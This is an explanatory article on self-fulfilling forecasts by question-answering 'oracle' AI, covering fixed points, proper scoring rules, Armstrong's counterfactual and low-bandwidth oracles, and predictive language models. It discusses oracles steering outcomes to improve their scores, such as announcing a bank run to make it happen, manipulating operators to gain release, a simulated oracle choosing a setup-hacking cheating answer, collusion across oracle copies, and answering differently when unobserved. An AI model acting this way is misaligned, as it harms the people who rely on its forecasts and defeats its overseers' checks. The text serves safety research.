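# Self-fulfilling predictions by oracle AI

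## How a forecast can change its own outcome, and what rewarding accuracy then encourages

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system that only answers questions. People read its answers and decide what to do. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined this design as a safety measure against a system far more capable than people, with flawed goals and great power to direct the future. Getting the goals right had proved harder than researchers expected, so it made sense to ask how much safety they could gain by restricting what the system does. An oracle that forecast epidemics or bank failures would still be very useful.

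An oracle AI that can only answer questions can still affect the world through its answers. A skilled oracle might use them to persuade its operators to give it more control. Even without persuasion, a forecast can change the event it predicts, because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. If an oracle that depositors trust announces that a bank will probably fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is called a performative prediction.

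### The reaction function and its fixed points

If an oracle announces a probability p for some event, f(p) is the event's true probability once people have heard the forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) calls f the reaction function. For an eclipse, f is flat because the announcement has no effect on the event. For a traffic jam, f slopes downwards because drivers avoid a road when a jam is forecast. For a bank run, it slopes upwards because depositors withdraw their money when they expect a run. A forecast p is a fixed point of f when f(p) = p, which means that the forecast is still correct after people have heard it. Such a forecast is also called a self-fulfilling or self-confirming prediction.

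Social scientists debated how public predictions affect their own outcomes decades before machine learning researchers took up the problem. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described; Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell the argument in *Performative Prediction*. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a sound bank ruined within days by a rumour that it was insolvent. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that a correct public prediction exists whenever outcomes respond continuously to the forecast. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues brought the problem into machine learning with a framework called performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it has to predict.

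The simplest case of the 1954 proof, with two outcomes, can be shown on a graph of f. The forecast is on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability is on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The graph starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because f is continuous, its graph must touch the diagonal at least once, and every point where it does is a fixed point. With more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists.

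If the probability of an event jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that matches the probability it produces. Suppose a government guarantees all deposits once the forecast probability of a bank run reaches 50%, so that the actual probability is 20% for forecasts of 50% or more and 80% for lower ones. No forecast is then accurate. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data. Even when a fixed point exists, it may be impossible to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast.

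*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removed much of this second difficulty. A forecaster who is allowed to randomise can learn from samples to make predictions that pass a chosen set of calibration tests (checks that, for instance, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time). This works even where f jumps, and in many cases it needs no more data or computation than ordinary prediction.

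A stronger condition guarantees that there is only one fixed point. The condition is that some number L below 1 satisfies |f(p) − f(p′)| ≤ L|p − p′| for every pair of forecasts p and p′. Moving the forecast by ten percentage points then moves the true probability by fewer than ten. If there were two fixed points, f would leave the gap between them unchanged, which is impossible because f shrinks every gap. If people respond more strongly to the forecast than this condition allows, there may be several fixed points.

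### A bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask what an expert, human or AI, would report if its only aim were a good accuracy score. In their example a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

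f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so f has three fixed points. Its slope reaches about 1.24 in the middle of the range, so the condition for a unique fixed point fails. Each fixed point would be an honest forecast. But a bank is much safer with a 10% chance of a run than with a 90% chance, and the announcement determines which of the two it faces.

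What the expert reports depends on how its principal scores it. A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast in the light of what happened. The rule is proper if reporting one's true belief earns the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. The quadratic score is strictly proper. It equals twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities. If the forecaster announces p and the true probability is q, the expected score works out as

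S(p, q) = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)² = [q² + (1 − q)²] − 2(p − q)².

In the second form, the bracket measures how predictable the event is, from 0.5 when the chances are even to 1 when the outcome is certain. The last term is a penalty for error. An ordinary forecaster cannot change the bracket, so it does best by setting p = q, which makes the penalty zero. But when q = f(p), the forecaster's announcement changes the bracket too.

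Putting the bank-run formula through this score gives the following figures.

| Report p | True probability f(p) | Predictability | Penalty for error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

A forecaster restricted to fixed points would never announce 0.6 and would be indifferent between the other two. Without that restriction, it does best by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement makes a run 94.6% likely, since f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946, and it scores 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892, more than any other report. Among reports that make the bank likely to survive, the best is about 3.1%, which scores 0.844. Announcing a run scores higher only because of the particular shape of f, and a slightly different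 curve would have favoured the bank's survival. The result is similar under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, whose negative is the training loss for large language models). The best report is then about 97.3%, which makes the probability of a run 93.7%.

The example contains two separate faults. First, the oracle's report is inaccurate, because it announces certainty when the true probability is 94.6%. Second, the forecaster has an incentive to cause the run, although nobody gave it any preference about banks. It prefers high scores, and a bank that is almost sure to collapse is easier to forecast than one with a 10% chance of collapsing.

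Either fault can occur without the other. If f(1) were exactly 1, announcing that a run was certain would be perfectly accurate and earn the highest score the rule allows, so the incentive to cause the run would be even stronger. This combination of accuracy and incentive is probably more dangerous, because checking forecasts against events would never expose it. Merton observed that human prophets can likewise cite the ruined bank as proof that they were right. Heitzig also sees the problem as the freedom to choose among self-consistent answers, and regards influence as the whole point of asking.

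### How general the problem is

A dishonest report can score higher than an honest one even when there is only one fixed point. For every strictly proper scoring rule, and every fixed point that gives each outcome some chance, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function with L below 1, and therefore no other fixed point, under which some dishonest report scores higher. This also happens with the linear functions in their simulations, f(p) = p* + α(p − p*). With a fixed point p* = 0.7 and a slope α = 0.2, the honest report of 70% scores 0.580 under the quadratic rule. A report of 76.7% raises the true probability to 71.3% and scores 0.585. A system that maximises its score will therefore choose the dishonest report, even though the gain is tiny.

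Such cases are typical. Starting from a fixed point, a very small exaggeration incurs almost no penalty for inaccuracy, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the resulting shift in the true probability raises the expected score roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. With two outcomes, the honest report can be optimal only if f is flat at that point or if the fixed point lies exactly where predictability is lowest (50% for the quadratic score). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth f is drawn at random from any distribution that does not concentrate on special cases, then with probability 1 no interior fixed point is optimal. The theorem does not cover fixed points that assign zero probability to some outcome.

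How large the error can get depends on the reaction function and on the scoring rule. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief q, which for the quadratic score is the predictability term above. Let g(p) be the slope of G at the report p, γ its curvature there, and Df(p) the sensitivity of the outcome to small changes in the report. Every optimal report then satisfies

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ · ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

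For the quadratic score and two outcomes, the bound reduces to |p − f(p)| ≤ L|p − ½|, so the error is at most L/2. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by two points, L is 0.2 and the optimal report can be off by as much as ten points. When L is below 1, the distance between the report and the fixed point is at most the bound divided by 1 − L.

Since the bound depends on the ratio of g to γ, one can try to design a scoring rule that keeps the ratio small everywhere. This is possible when there are two outcomes. For any L and any tolerance ε, some proper scoring rule keeps the error of every optimal report within ε. The rules in the proof raise the stakes exponentially as p grows, at a rate proportional to L/ε. A human expert might win millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds but only a few cents for accuracy near one half, and an AI system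 trained this way might forecast much worse in the low-stakes region. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that every rule that meets such a tolerance has similarly lopsided stakes, so designing a better rule will not remove the problem.

Even a perfect version would fix only the inaccuracy. G is still convex, so when there are several fixed points, the forecaster still favours one at an extreme. Under the exponential rule, if the probability of a run sets the stakes, the bank-run forecaster would settle on a forecast near 0.9.

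The repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. A forecaster can then shift probability between outcomes in a direction along which G stays level, and the proof constructs a reaction function in which such a shift makes the world more predictable. Some error remains under any scoring rule, and when influence is weak, the smallest error that anyone can guarantee is at least proportional to L. This seems to me the most damaging result for anyone hoping to solve the problem with a better scoring rule, because most questions people would want to put to an oracle have more than two possible answers.

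Simulations with untuned reaction functions give a rough idea of the size of the error. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions over five outcomes and computed the report with the best expected quadratic score for each. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948. The mean distance between the optimal report and the true probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. This error was above 0.138 for a quarter of the reports and below 0.042 for another quarter. The optimal report was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point.

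Error correlated more strongly with the distance of the fixed point from an even spread over the outcomes (0.41) than with the sensitivity of f, which measures the strength of the forecast's influence (0.31). These are toy worlds, and nobody has shown that random matrices describe how real audiences react to forecasts. But the results do show that sizeable errors don't require a specially built example.

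### Performatively optimal and performatively stable forecasts

The results so far concern a forecaster that counts its own effect on the outcome. In 2020, Perdomo and his co-authors introduced two terms that separate this case from one where the forecaster treats the outcome probabilities as fixed. A forecast p is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when its own effect on the outcome is counted, that is, if it maximises S(p, f(p)). A forecast p* is performatively stable if it has the best expected score when the probabilities are held fixed at f(p*), the values it produces. This means that p* maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all p.

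Under a strictly proper scoring rule the best report against fixed probabilities is those probabilities themselves, so a stable forecast has p* = f(p*) and is the same thing as a fixed point. In the bank-run example the stable forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the optimal forecast is 1. (In machine learning more broadly, a stable model may still be inaccurate, because the best model of a limited type may fit its own data badly. An oracle free to announce any probability does not have that problem.)

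Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference between optimality and stability in terms of learning and steering. A model can lower its loss by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means pushing the world towards a state that is easier to fit. Both count towards optimality, but only learning counts towards stability. In game-theoretic terms, the optimal forecaster moves first and anticipates the world's response, while the stable forecaster and the world move at the same time, each taking the other's move as given.

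An optimal forecast never scores worse than a stable one, so rewarding the best possible score encourages dishonest forecasts whenever the two differ. Some training procedures lead to stable forecasts instead, and a system trained that way would have no incentive to steer the outcome.

Stability is still a modest guarantee. Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every calibration test and yet have the largest squared error of all the predictors compared, when each is judged by the outcomes it brings about. The bank-run forecast of 0.6 comes close to this. It is exactly right but scores only 0.52, while a forecaster who always announced 50% would score 0.50. Stability also doesn't favour the outcome that depositors would want, since a forecast of 0.9 is as stable as one of 0.1.

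## Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

An oracle can increase its reward by influencing the world only if people read its answer and its reward depends on what happens next. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes preventing both conditions from holding at once. Its counterfactual oracle receives a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong's design assumes a worst-case oracle that maximises reward, may be arbitrarily intelligent, and can affect the world only through its answers. At least one possible answer would eventually trick people into releasing it, and release brings the highest possible reward. The oracle would therefore give that answer to any question. Its operators could remove this incentive by always switching it off before anyone reads the answer, but that would also remove its incentive to answer well.

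### How the design works

Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random draw that neither the oracle nor its users control then determines what happens to the answer.

- Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read the answer.
- Occasionally there is an erasure, written E. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic scorer records it, waits for the true value of F to arrive from a source chosen in advance, and pays the oracle S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

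The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise.

If erasures have probability ε, the expected reward is ε times the expected score given an erasure. Since ε is the same for every answer, it does not affect which answer is best. After an erasure nobody has read the answer o, so o cannot change F, and the expected value of F is a fixed number m = E(F | E). Armstrong and O'Rourke use scoring rules of the form S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is strictly convex. The expected score given an erasure is then g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score is highest when o = m, the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer.

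This calculation doesn't use the reaction function f. If the chance of a bank run with no forecast is 20%, a counterfactual oracle does best by announcing 20%, however predictable a collapse would be. Since m is a single number, the design also works when f has several fixed points or none.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) restates the argument with diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. No arrow leads to the reward when people read the answer, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world when the oracle can earn a reward, so the oracle never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world at once.

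### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies made fixed profits ranging from 25 down to 0. When the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and a company with baseline profit b made

public profit = 0.7b + 0.6 × forecast.

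If a company has a baseline of 6 and the oracle announces 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to announce 6, which is correct only if nobody hears it.

The network learned only from erased forecasts. In those cases a company's profit is always b, so the network could learn it exactly, and its error fell to zero. But publishing b produces a profit of 1.3b, so even a perfectly trained network is off by 0.3b when its forecast is published. Across the 26 companies, this gives a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts.

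### What the proof requires

The scorer must be impossible to manipulate. An answer that corrupted it could earn the top reward without anyone noticing, because nobody looks at erased answers. A scorer that only compares two numbers gives the oracle little to exploit, but it limits people to questions with measurable answers. They must also carry out the measurement whenever an answer is erased. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and reports the result to the scorer.

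The oracle must also care only about the current question. Shutting it down afterwards does not guarantee this, since an oracle that cared about the rewards of later copies could still use a published answer to help them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* assumes causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its own choice causes. An oracle that reasoned differently might expect similar oracles to choose as it does. It could then use its published answers to get the others rewarded, expecting them to do the same for it.

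After an erasure, the users must not put the same question to another oracle. Suppose that erasures have a probability of 1% and that the users ask oracle B whenever oracle A's forecast for the company above is erased. B announces 6. If people read that forecast, which happens 99% of the time, the profit is 7.8; otherwise it is 6. A's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78, because B's forecast will probably influence the outcome A has to predict. If the users keep asking new oracles until they can read an answer, each oracle has to predict a world in which people read a later oracle's answer. If all the oracles give the same answer, it must be 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast. No single oracle gains by exaggerating, but if f had several fixed points, any of them could be the answer that all the oracles give.

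Even people who never ask twice cannot stop others from running oracles. Suppose several investment funds each build a counterfactual oracle for the same market, with separate random draws. When an erasure hides one fund's forecast, its rivals are almost certainly still reading theirs. Each oracle then learns from a market that the other oracles' forecasts have already moved, and together they can arrive at self-fulfilling predictions. One remedy is a shared draw that erases every oracle's answer at once. Competitors would have to agree to lose all their forecasts at the same time, which may be the hardest condition to meet in finance.

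### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits which answers the oracle can give. The designers write a list of permitted answers, in the extreme case only "yes" and "no", and leave out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. For a broader range of questions, they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers. To ask which share will do best over the next week, they could list the companies and give the oracle a reward ranging from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst.

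People act on the answer before the oracle receives its reward, so the answer still influences the outcome. The design suits questions whose answer does not depend on whether people know it. It also suits questions that Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving", where the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still best after it is announced. The design is least suited to questions where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, such as "Will there be a run on this bank?", even if only two answers are permitted.

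The design can, with care, handle questions whose answers are hard to check. Suppose people want to know which of several research projects to fund. If they fund only the project the oracle recommends, they have nothing to compare it with. They can instead fund that project and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

Splitting a long answer between several oracles can defeat the limit on answer length. If five bits are safe but a question has 1,024 possible answers, two oracles could supply five bits each. Unless the users can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous message.

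### Four simulated oracles

In 2019 Armstrong compared four oracles in a simulation. Each announces a number x between −5 and 5, observes an outcome y, and has a loss of (x − y)². The outcome varies randomly around a mean f(x), which equals 2x + 2 for x up to −1, x + 1 between −1 and 1, and −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 above 1. The fixed points of f are −2 and 4. The standard deviation of the outcome is zero for x up to −2.5, 1 between −2.5 and 1, and x above 1, so high announcements make the outcome harder to predict. Armstrong also included a cheating answer at 2.5, which has a loss of zero and represents hacking the set-up or tricking a person.

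| Oracle | Where it settles | Expected loss there |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Low-bandwidth, 11 permitted answers | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 at either |
| High-bandwidth, 101 permitted answers | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 1 if erased, 2 if published |

The unaware oracle starts with a random forecast and then announces the average of all the outcomes it has seen. If it starts above −2, the outcomes raise its forecast towards 4. If it starts below −2, they lower its forecast to the bottom of the range. This happens in about three runs out of ten, because −2 is three tenths of the way up the range. A forecast of 4 is performatively stable and right on average, but it scores poorly, with a higher loss than the oracle had early in the run.

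The low- and high-bandwidth oracles spend the early turns trying out their permitted answers and then repeat whichever had the lowest average loss. The low-bandwidth oracle avoids the cheating answer, 2.5, only because it is limited to whole numbers. The high-bandwidth oracle can choose any multiple of 0.1. It finds the best legitimate answer, −2.5, with a loss of 0.25, but it also finds the cheating answer and gives only that answer from then on.

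On one turn in ten, called an erasure, the world receives a 0 instead of the counterfactual oracle's forecast. The oracle averages the outcomes of those turns only and settles at f(0) = 1. The cheating answer of 2.5 doesn't help it, because that answer never reaches the world on an erasure turn. Armstrong gave the oracle's loss as (x − 1)², which falls to zero but omits the outcome's constant variance of 1. Publishing the forecast of 1 produces a mean outcome of 2, so the forecast is again wrong when people receive it.

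### Predictors trained only on past data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had asked Armstrong whether the design was necessary. An ordinary machine-learning system fits a function to past data and does not search for the announcement that will score best. Armstrong at first agreed that such a predictor would avoid many of the problems. It drifts towards whichever fixed point its data lead to, with only a weak tendency to favour the more predictable ones. A manipulative message that works only if every digit is right could also be a fixed point, but the predictor would almost never reach it, because slightly different messages would not work and so would not move the predictor closer to it.

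Armstrong saw one weakness. Suppose f(x) = 1.5x − x³, which has fixed points near 0.71 and −0.71 that attract nearby forecasts. If early outcomes happen to be high at even hours and low at odd hours, the predictor may learn to use the hour in its forecasts. It then announces 0.71 at even hours and −0.71 at odd hours, and every forecast comes true. Each outcome adds to the evidence for the pattern, even though the forecasts are causing the pattern.

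A critic then pointed out that a predictor that could find only fixed points close to its past data was generalising badly, and that a more capable one could infer where the others were without past data near them. Armstrong agreed, withdrew the earlier argument, and concluded that all oracles with self-confirming predictions have problems.

The design can keep its random erasures even if the system has no reward. In Armstrong's sequence-predictor version, the system receives a record of past observations and predictions, with a special mark wherever an erasure occurred. It always predicts the next observation as if that mark had just appeared. Since nobody reads an erased prediction, it cannot affect the outcome it describes. Comparing this forecast with one made without the mark also shows how much announcing the prediction would change the outcome.

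Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, connects the design to standard machine learning. The model keeps learning while people use it, and a random draw picks the cases it learns from. The draw comes after the model has answered, so if the model cannot predict it, the training cases are a fair sample of the questions people ask. Christiano had proposed the same method, under the name "counterfactual oversight", for training systems to imitate human judgement.

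### Answers about a world in which nobody reads them

The samples still differ in whether anyone reads the answer. Heitzig objects that the forecast is for a world where no one reads it, so a person who has read it is not in that world, and knew this when asking. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer "describes the wrong world". The error is largest when people trust the oracle and react strongly to it.

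Opinion has also shifted among researchers working on Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommended asking such a system what would happen if its output were deleted immediately. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead have their system predict what would follow from publishing a given answer.

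The reply to Heitzig is that people often do want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes that the warning will prevent them. A regulator who learns that a bank has a 20% chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast can act on that figure, and a successful rescue would not make the forecast a bad one. Depositors deciding whether to leave their money in the bank instead need the probability of a run once everyone has read the forecast. A counterfactual oracle is therefore better at warning of things people can prevent than at making forecasts they have to plan around.

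### Learning from rare erasures

If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but hide more of the answers that people wanted. The zero reward on published answers can also mislead a learning algorithm. If it treats each zero as a measure of the answer's quality, it will learn from 99% of its data that every answer is equally worthless. The simplest fix is to exclude published answers from training, as in the company experiment. The oracle would also need fewer scored answers if it were trained on past data first and erasures were used only to correct it as the world changes.

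Some answers take too long to check for the oracle to learn from them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking how to secure a healthy climate 100 years from now, since nobody can wait a century to decide the reward. Erasing the answer to an urgent question that arises only once is just as awkward, because the users lose the answer and must not ask another oracle.

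*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so people never lose an answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* identifies a risk with such imagined erasures. If the imagined situation contradicts the oracle's data, its probability is zero, and a probability conditional on it is zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so the oracle is again free to choose its answer. Real erasures, even very rare ones, avoid this problem because they have a positive probability.

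### Self-fulfilling answers that training never rewarded

If a model's answers never affect the data that train it, training never rewards a self-fulfilling prophecy. A very capable model might still work out from general knowledge that such prophecies exist, and give one when people are reading. In the most extreme version, an oracle completing a text considers that a hostile AI may have taken over the world and filled it with completions designed to corrupt the oracle. It judges one of these to be the most likely continuation, writes it, and is corrupted by it. This scenario seems far-fetched, but the general concern does not depend on it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that several ways of answering can fit the same historical data equally well. An oracle that predicts the real world and one that predicts a counterfactual world may give the same answers until people start using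 them.

Real erasures can distinguish the two. For the company with a baseline of 6, an oracle that announces the self-fulfilling 10.5 is wrong by 4.5 whenever there is an erasure, and training corrects it. This works only if the oracle cannot tell in advance which answers people will read. If it can, it may announce 6 when its answer will be scored and anything when people will read it, since published answers get no reward. Even if the draw is unpredictable, the proof covers only an oracle that maximises R. If training has produced some other goal that the oracle can advance by influencing its readers, it may accept a low score on one answer in a hundred to influence them with the other 99.

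## Language models as predictors of a world they influence

Armstrong's oracle learns from a reward that its designers choose, whereas developers of large language models begin by training a system to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what people could safely do with such a system if it were only a predictor. Their working hypothesis is that a language model is a predictive model, meaning one that estimates what observations the world will produce, given other observations. They also list alternatives, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power.

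### Cameras and conditioning

In a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and others, an AI system predicts what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the footage may look just as it would with the diamond in place. The diamond matters to the prediction only insofar as it affects the footage. A language model's "camera" is the process that turns the world into training text. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape it, filter it and split it into tokens. Predicting this text well requires some representation of the world, because what people write depends on what is happening around them.

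A prompt then works as evidence. Conditioning a predictive model means giving it observations and asking what would follow. The model infers which states of the world most likely produced them and continues from there. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is a fair guess about a document with that title. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote the opening of a report that claimed to present a solution. Nothing guaranteed that the solution would be real, because people can condition only on observations, such as a document that claims success.

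Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and ignores later ones. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, describes predictors that are not myopic. One that maximised its total accuracy over all the questions it ever answered would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, and one that minimised its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. Either could use its current answer to bring that about. Pre-training scores predictions one at a time, so it is plausible, but not certain, that it produces a myopic model. Even a myopic predictor would still have an incentive to influence the event it is currently predicting.

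### How the model's own answer enters the forecast

A language model predicts a world in which people consult predictive models. To forecast next year's share prices accurately, it has to account for the outputs of those models, which may include its own. Its forecast can affect prices directly, through the people who read it, or indirectly, through other AI systems that predict it.

As with any oracle trained on historical data, training neither rewards nor penalises a language model for considering how its predictions affect the world, so whether it does so depends on how it generalises. Its training text contains plenty of human reasoning about forecasts and how people will respond to them, which gives the model examples to follow.

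A model that reasons about its own answer might stop the regress early, for instance by assuming some spread of likely answers and going only a few levels deep. This isn't necessarily dangerous, but nobody knows what spread it would assume. Or the model might search for an answer that stays correct once announced. If there are several, even a myopic model that maximises accuracy would choose the one that makes the outcome most predictable. (The best-scoring answer usually lies near a fixed point rather than exactly on it, as the bank-run example showed.) Hubinger and colleagues argue that even maximising accuracy, an apparently harmless aim, is unsafe, and that an unknown aim would probably be worse. They do not claim that models will generally maximise accuracy.

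One example is a model trained on past share prices and news. Its owners ask for the price of a share one year ahead and trade on the answer, and the model has learned enough to predict that they will. If it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls. A predicted rise might also have come true. Nobody specified which of these predictions the model should choose. Dead people are easier to predict than living ones, so the results could be very bad if the model favors whatever is easiest to predict.

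Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to doubt that training produces this preference. Suppose forecasts of 80% and 30% would each be accurate if announced. Under the quadratic score, the first has an expected score of 0.68 and the second 0.58, so a system that maximises its score announces 80%. A system that has learned to report the probabilities it estimates has no preference between them. The two systems do equally well on historical data, but the honest one is simpler because it doesn't have to work out which report scores highest. This seems a good argument against expecting deliberate steering from pre-training alone. However, it leaves open which of the two forecasts the honest system would give, and that forecast would still determine how likely the event is.

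### Why looking good is weak protection

People tend not to carry out a plan when they hear that it will end in disaster. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this selects for futures that look good to the people reading about them, which may not actually be good. People judge the distant future badly, and a model searching for predictable outcomes would have an incentive to find ones that readers approve of without understanding.

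A prediction can fulfil itself even when everyone recognises the outcome as bad. When investors hear that a share will fall, each does better by selling, even though all of them would prefer that nobody sold. Depositors in a bank run face the same choice.

Hudson and Treutlein argue that a forecast only has to look good enough for people to go along with it. If extra appeal would not change what they do, the model gains nothing by adding it. This weakens the worry that models will predict ever more seductive futures, but it does not address the case of the investors.

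### Asking about a world that ignores the answer

The obvious way to prevent self-fulfilling predictions is to condition the model on a world in which nobody reads its answer, but this can lead it to describe a world run by a deceptive AI. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the model has to infer why they ignored this one, and one explanation is that such an AI has already taken control.

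Hubinger and colleagues prefer that people commit to ignoring the answer whenever a quantum random number generator produces a particular number, and then condition the model on that number coming up. This moves Armstrong's erasure from the reward into the prompt. The random draw gives an innocent explanation for an unusual event. But the prompt contains only a report that the number came up, and a deceptive AI could have faked that report.

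Suppose an honest generator produces the number once in 1,000 draws, and the model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile AI controlling the generator, in which case the AI would certainly fake that result. Conditioning on the number coming up raises that probability to about 9%. If an honest generator produces the number once in 100 draws, the probability rises only to about 1%. Conditioning on a more likely result is therefore safer, but it still raises the probability of foul play somewhat. People in the predicted world may also become suspicious after seeing an unlikely number appear exactly when someone needed it. They may think they are in a simulation, where this would be unsurprising, and behave accordingly.

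Hubinger and colleagues regard other predictors as the more serious obstacle. A model's answer can affect the outcome even if nobody reads it, because another company's model may be predicting what it would have said, and people may be reading that prediction.

### Asking only about the past

A forecast cannot change what has already happened, so people could avoid self-fulfilling predictions by asking only about times before the model existed. They could ask about the short period between the latest training data and the model's completion, or about an invented past that departs from the historical record. An invented past could run for decades without any AI and might yield deep research, but the model was trained on records of what actually happened, and its predictions may not stray far from them.

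In both cases the model's only evidence about later events is its own existence. It might treat this as a fixed fact and make every imagined history lead to its own construction, so that it would be predicting itself again. Keeping to the short gap does not rule this out, because the date of construction can differ between imagined histories. The resulting prophecies might fulfil themselves only in the imagined world. Hubinger and colleagues think that could be tolerable, unless the same answer also influences readers in the real world in the same way.

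A model might also reason that similarly trained systems will answer as it does. It could then choose an answer that would be self-fulfilling for all of them, even in a world where the model itself does not exist.

### Consequence-blindness

Both remedies depend on finding questions whose outcomes the model does not influence. Hudson and Treutlein describe a "consequence-blind" predictor, which would be safe on any question because it does not account for how its own prediction affects the outcome. It treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has no incentive to favor one outcome over another.

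Asking an oracle about an imaginary world, such as one without oracles, does not by itself prevent it from choosing its answer for the effect on the real world. Similarly, a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows that the fight is fictional but may still answer to impress friends.

Blindness alone does not rule out fixed points either. Suppose the predictor has an accurate model of the world, including a computer that people consult, but does not recognise that computer as itself. To predict what the computer will say, it has to predict a system that is predicting the same thing, and it may settle on a self-consistent answer. Hudson and Treutlein suggest changing the predictor's model of the world so that the computer is replaced by something simpler that gives fixed probabilities. In the bank-run example, a stand-in that always announces 50% makes the true probability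 47.6%, so the predictor reports 47.6%, the only answer, without searching for a fixed point. Somebody has to choose the stand-in, however, and the answer is slightly wrong once published, because announcing 47.6% makes the probability 44.6%.

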